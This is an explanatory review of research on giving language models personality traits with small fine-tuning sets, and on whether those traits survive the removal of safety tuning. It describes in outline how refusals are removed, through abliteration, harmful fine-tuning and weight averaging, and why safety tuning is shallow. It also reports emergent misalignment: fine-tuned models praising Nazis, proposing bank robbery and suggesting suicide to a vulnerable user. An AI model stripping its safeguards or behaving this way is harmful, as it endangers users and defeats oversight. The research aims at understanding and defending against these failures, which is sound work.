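# Whether small training sets can give language models lasting personality traits that survive the removal of safety tuning

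## What counts as a trait, a small training set and removed safety tuning

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chat assistants built on these models have recognisable manners, which developers shape on purpose. Some are brisk, while others are effusive or prone to flattery. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, can change these manners by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples. That set can be surprisingly small. It is much less clear whether the new trait lasts. The hardest case is a model that later loses its safety tuning, the part of its training that taught it to refuse or redirect harmful requests.

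This case arises in practice, since copies of openly released models with their refusals removed circulate widely. It also bears on where a model's character resides, because a trait that disappears along with the refusals may well have depended on the same training. But few experiments have installed a trait with little data, removed the safety tuning and then measured the trait again. Most of the evidence comes from studies of individual steps, and those studies use "trait", "small" and "removed" in different senses.

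### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained on a vast body of text only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model has no default character. It imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common online.

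Everything after that is post-training. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy good answers, and rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on chats that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank competing replies and used reinforcement learning to push the model towards the kind they preferred. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers users as an assistant. Safety tuning is part of post-training. So is character training, which Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, describes as changing the weights to give a model a stable base persona. A persona is the character a model presents, a bundle of traits that occur together.

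Post-training changes how models answer personality questionnaires. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the Big Five, the standard five-trait scheme of personality psychology. The tuned versions scored about one and a half standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their Big Five answers also varied 40% less under repeated questioning.

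Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a less resource-intensive method, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The original network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The adapted network multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while an adapter of rank four (B has four columns, A four rows) holds about 98,000. For GPT-3 as a whole, the trainable part can be as little as 0.01% of the model.

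Subtracting BA gives back the original weights, which makes adapters convenient for experiments on character. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* trained one adapter per trait, which allowed the traits to be scaled, inverted and combined by simple arithmetic on the matrices.

Prompting and steering are two other ways to give a model a persona, and neither changes its weights. A user can prompt the model to write as a burnt-out employee, but the persona disappears when the prompt is removed. Steering changes the activations, which are the vectors each layer produces while the network processes text. Researchers average the activations over replies that show a trait and subtract the average over replies that suppress it. The difference is a persona direction, which they can add or remove while the model runs.

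### Style and disposition

A stylistic trait is a stable habit of expression, such as terseness, profanity or humour. A dispositional trait is a stable tendency in what the model chooses, such as caution, optimism or flattery.

The 11 personas that Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained in *Open Character Training* include some that change only a model's manner and some that change its choices. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, all declined, each in its own voice. The sycophantic persona, which always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes, does change the model's choices, as does the misaligned persona, which hides harm inside helpful-sounding advice.

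A model's style can affect its safety. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that fine-tuning for social warmth weakens a model's safety under adversarial prompting. Earlier work had already tied such fine-tuning to factual errors and sycophancy. A finding that profanity survives the removal of refusals is therefore weak evidence that caution would survive too, because caution overlaps with the behavior that was removed.

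### Measuring a trait, and why self-report is weak evidence

Researchers measure traits in roughly three ways. The easiest is to give the model a questionnaire written for people, such as the Big Five Inventory, and score its agreement with statements like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Researchers can also have a second model rate the first model's free text for the trait, or give the model a task in which its choices reveal the trait. Han and colleagues adapted a card game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains from good cards and losses from bad ones. To test for sycophancy, they posed a moral dilemma, then posed it again with a user's contrary opinion and checked whether the model's answer flipped. Maiya and colleagues used a related method, scoring which of two traits a model adopts when free to choose.

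Most of the literature measures traits with questionnaires, which are a poor guide to behaviour. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then looked for links between the scores and task performance. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on humans predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also prompted the models to be agreeable and tested whether one could detect the persona from the outputs alone. It was easy to detect from self-reported agreeableness, which had a regression coefficient of 3.95, but not from sycophancy in the task, which had a coefficient of 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

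The questions may have been unsuitable, because human inventories ask about things like parties and worries, and models may not differ in those ways. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on darker traits, cites cases of models agreeing both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

 For *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, such contradictions are grounds for doubting that the scores measure personality at all.

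Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested that excuse with 300 new items about ways models do differ, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people and a panel of judge models rated the models' free text on the same traits. People and judge models agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of .51 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 none). The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09. Raters agreed most about which models were guarded, yet self-reported guardedness correlated −.14 with their ratings. Self-reported verbosity, a stylistic trait, correlated better with ratings, at .40, but with only 25 models the margin of error still includes zero.

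Judge models also need checking, because they may share a bias with the models they rate. On responsiveness, a broad "good assistant" trait, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Contreras calls this result suggestive because it rests on a single test.

Models' answers about themselves can sometimes predict their behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a specific task, for example whether they would flip cards carefully in a card game. Within one conversation, the answers predicted risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy about as well as people's stated intentions predict their behaviour (an average correlation of .40), while Big Five answers predicted nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the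 link for sycophancy collapsed, which suggests the earlier answer had been acting as a prompt. A link remained for implicit bias, which training fixes more firmly.

Self-report can therefore still be of some use for studying traits stored in the weights. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the average misalignment score of models' self-descriptions rose from 0.043 to 0.525 after training on bad examples and fell to 0.187 after corrective training. Questionnaire answers can evidently reflect a large change in the weights, but they remain weak evidence that behaviour has changed to match.

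### Four senses of persistence

A trait can persist in at least four senses:

- across prompts, so that it appears whatever the user asks and in every fresh conversation;
- across a long conversation, so that it is as strong at the end as at the start;
- after further training on something else;
- after the removal of safety tuning.

A trait that is stable by one measure may not be stable by another. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) prompted models to play patients and gave them a clinical questionnaire. For five of six models, scores varied by only 2–4% on average between conversations. Yet over a single conversation with nine neutral exchanges, scores rose gradually in four of five models. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-reports of strongly drawn personas rose by only 0.20 between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Observer ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7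 to 4.0 points, depending on the wording of the prompt, a decline that a self-report questionnaire alone would have missed.

As *CAPE* (2025) points out, personality evaluations of models usually ignore earlier conversation, so most would not detect changes within a conversation. How steady a model's personality appears between conversations also depends on the test. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that scores were unstable at all the model sizes they tested and despite the remedies they tried, including questionnaires adapted for language models.

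The drifting personas above came from prompts, and Lambert reports that trained personas are more robust. But withstanding a hostile prompt is still persistence in the everyday sense, because the model's weights stay the same. Tests with hostile prompts cannot show what happens to a persona when someone changes the weights again.

### How small is small

A training set can be small in its number of examples, its number of tokens or the number of training steps it takes, and a set that is small by one measure may not be small by another. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, shifted models' behaviour with as few as 36 questionnaire items on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. That is a small number of examples, and the items would fit on a page or two. The shift reached beyond the training items, which matters because a model trained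 on one questionnaire may only be repeating the answers it learned when it fills in another.

Token counts can mislead when a training set repeats the same text. The training examples in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) are personality statements for the model to accept or reject. The same instruction of about ninety words precedes each statement, so much of the training text is repetition. The same number of long dialogues would contain far more varied text.

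Steps are the measure that studies of "tiny" datasets most easily obscure. At each step the training procedure adjusts the weights after reading a batch of examples. Ten examples, taken one at a time and repeated for a hundred passes, make 1,000 adjustments. Maiya and colleagues specify each persona with about ten written statements, which sounds slight, but the last stage of their training uses 12,000 transcripts. They go through these once, in batches of 32, for 375 adjustments. By steps, the ten-example run is the heavier intervention of the two, and it pushes the model towards the same few sentences every time. (The size of each adjustment matters as well, and researchers set that separately.)

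A small adapter also does not imply a small training set. The adapter's size limits the form of the change to the weights, but a researcher can train a tiny adapter on millions of examples.

### Three ways of undoing safety tuning

Researchers remove safety tuning in three broad ways. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that methods which remove refusals equally well can differ widely in how much else they change. In a study of character, what a trait's survival or disappearance can prove therefore depends on how much else the method changed.

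Refusal removal, also called abliteration, is the narrowest of the routes. It edits the weights to delete the internal direction associated with refusing. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses copies edited in this way as stand-ins for models without safety tuning because most capabilities stay intact, though *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) records a drop in truthfulness. The copies are also imperfect stand-ins because safety tuning may have taught the model a careful tone, a habit of hedging or a concern for the user, which deleting the refusal direction may not remove. A trait that survives the edit therefore did not depend on that direction, but it may still depend on the rest of the safety tuning.

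Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on harmful answers, which removes its refusals by design or as a side effect. It can also give the model a new character. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, behaved harmfully on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. If a cheerful model turns hostile after such training, its cheerfulness may have depended on the safety tuning, or the new training may have overwritten it. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations without a control model trained on harmless text for as long. A trait's survival is more informative here than after refusal removal, because the trait has also withstood further training.

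The remaining route moves the weights back towards the base model. İrsoy and colleagues did this with 18 models for a harmless purpose, to improve performance on tasks where the model learns from a few examples in its prompt. They took a weighted average of the base and instruction-tuned weights, and every model did best on those tasks with its post-training at less than full strength. The models usually lost some ability to follow instructions. The method is a blunt test of whether a personality trait lasts, because it weakens all of post-training in proportion, including the assistant character as well as the refusals. A trait may therefore fade because the assistant character that carried it has weakened.

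The order of training also matters here. Averaging the weights shrinks a trait learned during post-training, along with everything else learned at that stage. If the trait was trained afterwards in a separate adapter, the adapter's own weights keep their full strength, but the model weights beneath it are no longer the ones it was trained to modify.

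## The view that post-training adds only a thin layer of style

On one view, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, its skills and a wide range of voices, and post-training only teaches it which voice to use. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this the superficial alignment hypothesis ("alignment" is their word for post-training). They held that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use in conversation with a user. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. This would explain why a little text can give a model a new manner, and it suggests that removing that manner should also take little training.

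### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. The researchers trained in batches of 32 and picked a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass through the set, after roughly 160 to 310 updates to the weights. The last stage of Maiya and colleagues' character training used somewhat more, 375.

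They then showed crowd workers 300 new prompts, each with one answer from the tuned model, LIMA, and one from a rival, and asked which was better. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback (all as of April 2023). They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, training on more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but training on up to 16 times as much data did not.

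The training set contained no conversations, and LIMA stopped following the user's request within three exchanges in six of ten test chats. The researchers added 30 dialogues, trained the base model afresh on all 1,030 examples and repeated the chats. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the ability to converse came from pretraining and that the dialogues only brought it out, since 30 dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse. Ten chats are a small test, but the improvement was large enough to make this conclusion reasonable.

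### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this view directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%. They classed the remaining tokens, roughly 8%, as shifted.

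Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as thanks and greetings, connectives like "However", and the words that open a list. Others belonged to apologies, refusals and safety warnings. The words that carried information mostly did not shift, and the two models agreed more closely as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues then tested base models without any further training, giving them only a prompt with a fixed instruction and three example answers. Strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the developers' own tuned versions on a test set that Lin and colleagues had assembled.

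The 77.7% figure somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis, because the base model predicted each token after seeing the tuned model's answer up to that point. Once an answer has begun politely, a base model will continue politely. The agreement therefore shows that a base model can keep up a manner, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would have adopted that manner unprompted. The count also gives every token equal weight, so if a tuned model answers "No" where the base model would have answered "Yes", only one token counts as shifted even though the answer is reversed.

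Style and substance are harder to separate in newer models. In models trained to reason at length, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found that the shifted tokens were still mostly stylistic, but now included words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A model that writes "wait" may go on to check its work, so the word can be both a mannerism and part of a method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the comparison after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and found that very few tokens shifted, concentrated among terms used in computation and reasoning.

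### Safety tuning and the first few tokens

Safety tuning appears to be thin in a further sense. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mostly changes how an answer begins. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions part. At each position in an answer it is

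D = Σ P_tuned(x) · log [P_tuned(x) / P_base(x)],

where the sum runs over every token x that could come next. The researchers computed D along a fixed set of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both model families they examined, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, it was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

The refusals were formulaic. Llama 2's chat version opened 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma opened 96.7% with "I am unable". A base model needs little more than such an opening to refuse, evidently because it learned during pretraining how an apology continues. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prescribed opening, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

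Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example refusals do not start by complying and then stop, so the model never learns to stop once it has started to comply. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a bad beginning to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that under its assumptions the training signal stays concentrated on the early positions from one update to the next.

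Other training methods have a stronger effect later in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Shallow safety tuning therefore results from common training practice, and a model trained differently might lose either more or less of its character when its refusals are removed.

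### Predictions for small data, later training and refusal removal

If post-training adds only a thin layer of style, a few hundred consistent examples should be enough to give a model a manner that was common in its pretraining text, and further examples should add little.

If a style is only a choice among formats the model already knows, another small training set in a different style should be able to replace it. The tendency of tuned models to revert towards their earlier behaviour would fit this view.

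The prediction for refusal removal is less definite, because the hypothesis does not cover whether parts of the layer can be removed separately. If refusals depend mainly on the opening tokens, removing refusals should leave humour or terseness intact, which run through a whole answer. Caution looks more vulnerable, since Lin and colleagues found that the shifted tokens included warnings and disclaimers as well as refusals. None of the studies below tests this prediction directly.

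### The critics and the defenders' reply

LIMA was judged largely by which answers people preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed how misleading that measure can be in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on a maths test, and the maths copy scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time.

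They also sorted the mistakes models made after training on different amounts of maths data. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. This supports the hypothesis as it applies to style, but is evidence against the claim that post-training changes only style. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found a similar division in a small model, where minimal examples taught the form of a worked answer and later reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

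In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the effect of post-training a shallow change could reproduce. They froze the base model except for its last matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each token, and trained a correction to that matrix to imitate the tuned model's output. The corrected Llama 2 models matched the tuned ones on tests of safety and toxicity, but on average they recovered only 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness.

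A shallow change can therefore be enough to make a model refuse, but a small training set will not necessarily produce that change. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the LIMA examples, 13 of which decline a harmful or hostile request, its harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while the official chat version scored 1.00. The LIMA data made the model more likely to answer requests but not much better at declining harmful ones.

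The most developed defence comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They argue that the dispute arose because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and they restate the hypothesis in terms of information. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

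C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ },

the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program may contain training data, an adapter or a prompt, so the definition puts all three ways of adapting a model on one scale. The hypothesis becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths, a test on which the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

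The restated hypothesis requires only that a good score be easy to reach, so it can hold even if performance keeps improving with more data. This answers the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, and a similar one from Lambert. The defenders reply to Chen and colleagues that superficial knowledge need not be in the output layer, and that training only this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model.

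The defence succeeds partly by claiming less. A short program can have large effects, and its length does not show how easily someone could reverse them. The same experiments also make post-training look substantial. The pretrained SmolLM3 3B needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best maths score, whereas beyond about a kilobyte, longer programs hardly helped the post-trained models. (Their post-training had included practice material for the same test, which may explain part of the difference.)

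Post-training also changes more than the last steps of the computation. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models' internal representations largely fitted the hypothesis, since the relevant information was already there and post-training mainly changed how the answers used it. But in the two models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, the weights responsible for this change were in the early layers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data also made one model better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages.

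### From format to dispositions

Most of this evidence concerns format, skill and refusal. Studies of opinions, biases and choices come closer to dispositional traits, but they only partly support the hypothesis.

Models can acquire opinions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion during post-training. When they trained the smallest Llama on real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, almost entirely in the first 9% of training. The same base model became more supportive of immigration when trained on synthetic task instructions instead. The hypothesis would predict this speed, but a stance on immigration is more than a format, and here it depended on the tuning data. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the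 base model already had every stance available and the data only selected one.

How easy it is to remove an opinion depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models on survey questions that divide social groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The models' new leanings carried over, more weakly, to questions outside the training set. The researchers then tried to rebalance eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture worked for all eleven. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed them when the mixture was even. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture.

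Other dispositions seem to come from pretraining and to survive a great deal of tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They trained each of two base models on both models' instruction data, about 350,000 examples per set. The results grouped more by base model than by instruction data, scoring 0.104 and 0.028 respectively on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means none. Those groups are loose, though the pattern recurred in two other model families. The finding supports the claim that pretraining supplies most of what a model does, and weakens the claim that tuning changes it easily. But neither instruction set was aimed at the biases, so targeted training might have changed them more.

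Post-training can also override pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training removed most of the effect of different pretraining data on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, although the results for psychopathy were inconclusive.

The clearest evidence that trait training changes more than style comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*. They trained four small models towards either "thinking" (logic and consistency) or "feeling" (empathy and personal values), two poles of the Myers–Briggs personality scheme. The training barely changed scores on tests of maths, science and reading, as the thin-layer view would predict, but it did change the models' judgements and choices. When Llama 3.2 3B interpreted indirect replies to questions, the thinking version called 2.7% of them unclear and the feeling version 72.4%, against 23.9% for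 the model before this training. In conversations about film recommendations, the feeling version asked for more information in 74.8% of its replies and the thinking version in 5.9%. But each version learned from 12,159 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a set the size of LIMA's could change choices as much as it changes tone.

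## The view that training selects a character already learned in pretraining

One view is that pretraining teaches a model many whole characters, each with its own manner, opinions and tendencies, and later training makes the model more likely to act as one of them. This better explains why teaching a model to be more "feeling" also changed how it interprets an indirect reply, which would not happen if post-training only chose a tone of voice. A little text could then change a model a great deal, as on the thin-layer view, but examples of one behaviour should also bring out others that the same sort of person tends to show, even if the training set contains no examples of them.

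### Models as simulators of characters

The idea is slightly older than ChatGPT. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that safety researchers in the 2010s debated whether it was safest to build AIs that pursue goals, follow orders or answer questions. In September 2022 a writer using the name Janus argued that language models such as GPT were simulators rather than any of these. The preface to *Simulacra and Simulation*, a selection of Janus's work, explains that the term refers to the way a base model imitates whoever wrote the text it is given. That text is rarely enough to identify the writer, so the model has to allow for many possible writers at once.

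Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) applied this idea to chat assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They wrote it for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and do not claim that the core idea is original. A base model has to keep track of what each character wants to continue a story, such as one in which Linda asks a colleague for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. They argue that a chat assistant is another such character, which they call the Assistant, and that the model writes its lines in a dialogue with the user.

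*The Persona Selection Model* states this view formally in terms of probability. Pretraining teaches the model a probability distribution over possible characters. Every training example, a prompt x with an answer y, is then evidence about the Assistant. It raises the probability of characters who would be likely to answer x with y and lowers the probability of those who would answer differently.

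Under this view, one predicts the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would give that answer. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century might. Plain statements about the Assistant also count as evidence of what it is like. One model trained on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" responded in German when told to answer as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of German replies.

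Under this theory, a model can still learn new skills in post-training, and the Assistant can differ from one conversation to the next because the prompt is also evidence about the character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does.

### How a few examples could overcome long odds

Treating examples as evidence gives a simple reason why a small training set might be enough. If each example is r times as likely to come from a new character as from the usual Assistant, then after n examples

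odds after training = odds before training × rⁿ.

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a certain gloomy character start at 1 to 10,000, and that r is 3 (both numbers are invented). Nine examples multiply the odds by 3⁹, or 19,683, which brings them to about 2 to 1 in favour. After eight examples, the odds are still about 3 to 2 against.

In this calculation, the character's rarity matters far less than how distinctive each example is. A character a hundred times rarer would need only about four more examples. If r were 1.1 instead of 3, the original character would need 97 examples just to reach even odds. A small set should therefore work best when its examples are distinctive. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts one such case, in which 90 biographical answers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Hitler.

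The calculation assumes that the character is already in the model's repertoire, since a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied. It also assumes that the examples are independent pieces of evidence, which nine paraphrases of the same gloomy remark are not. Finally, it assumes only one rival character, whereas a real model could represent many explanations for gloomy answers, including a passing mood.

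The calculation's largest assumption is that fine-tuning updates a model the way evidence would update an ideal reasoner. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this claim somewhat too strong. It fails, for example, when training repeats the same examples. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from rereading them, but each pass can still change a model's weights. So the calculation makes it plausible that a handful of examples could be enough, but it doesn't estimate how many a real model needs.

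This view also suggests that different ways of removing safety tuning should affect character differently. Deleting the refusal direction adds no training examples, so it gives the model no new evidence about which character is speaking. An installed sense of humour should therefore survive the edit, as the thin-layer view also predicts, unless the character depended partly on refusing. Harmful fine-tuning adds evidence of a harmful character, so it could overwrite even traits unrelated to refusal. The experiments that did most to inspire the theory are relevant to this kind of fine-tuning.

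### Insecure code and its controls

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model was trained on the set once, in batches of four, for 1,500 weight updates. It then wrote insecure code, as expected, but in conversations unrelated to programming it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

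How often it did so depends on the questions. The commonly quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model behaved in general, but it is still high for answers that nothing in the training set demonstrated.

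Two control datasets support the selection view. One paired the main experiment's requests with secure code. The other, which Dubiński and colleagues describe in detail, kept the insecure answers but had users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Because the educational set kept the same answers, learning to write insecure code cannot by itself explain the change in character in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a helpful assistant would also have written the educational answers, so those answers gave no reason to infer malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully when praised for real bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

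The educational control later proved less clean than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, trained GPT-4.1 on the same set, then placed the usual test questions inside a request that, like the training prompts, mentioned preparing materials for a class. An average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. Defenders of persona selection can explain this because they already hold that the prompt helps determine which character speaks. But they had explained the original, clean result just as easily, so neither result is a strong test of the theory.

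Schreiber and Goldstein's results are harder to reconcile with this view. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. The misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had acquired 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint at which they were no worse aligned than copies trained on secure code. If models learned to write insecure code by adopting a malicious character, they should have become misaligned as they acquired the skill.

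A defender could answer that insecure code is weak evidence about character, since competent and well-meaning programmers often write it. Examples that reveal more about character should then cause misalignment faster, and they did when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average only 39% of the way through training. The researchers offer the simpler explanation that their test contains questions about safety and harm that closely resemble the medical training data. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

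### A feature for a toxic character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the character inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first widened the range of training data by generating 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and pairing them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields and stayed aligned after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

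To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, drawn from a very large stock, in the hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept. Theirs had 2.1 million features and learned them from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. The search went in four steps:

1. They ran the original and the misaligned models on the same test questions and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
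2. They took the 1,000 most promising features and steered the original model with each one, keeping those that made it misaligned without making it incoherent.
3. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way to see whether the same features would suppress the bad behaviour.
4. They read the pretraining passages that activated each feature most.

Ten features passed. The one with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, which fits the theory well because a sarcastic person could also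 plausibly write terrible advice.

The autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so the toxic persona feature is good evidence that fine-tuning drew on something the model already represented. Marks and colleagues cite further work that found directions tied to character in base models too. Steering in both directions also shows that the feature causally affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feature is a complete character. Different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten features and led to different kinds of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched a single feature. Training may therefore select something less than a complete character.

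*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment, which suggests that the bad character was already there underneath. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for erosion, since the models that were best aligned at the start tended to worsen most (a correlation of −0.60), though they caution that those models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained as an assistant but never trained to refuse requests. Before it was trained on any bad advice, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of faults in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not malicious in general. After training on wrong answers, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did with the same training.

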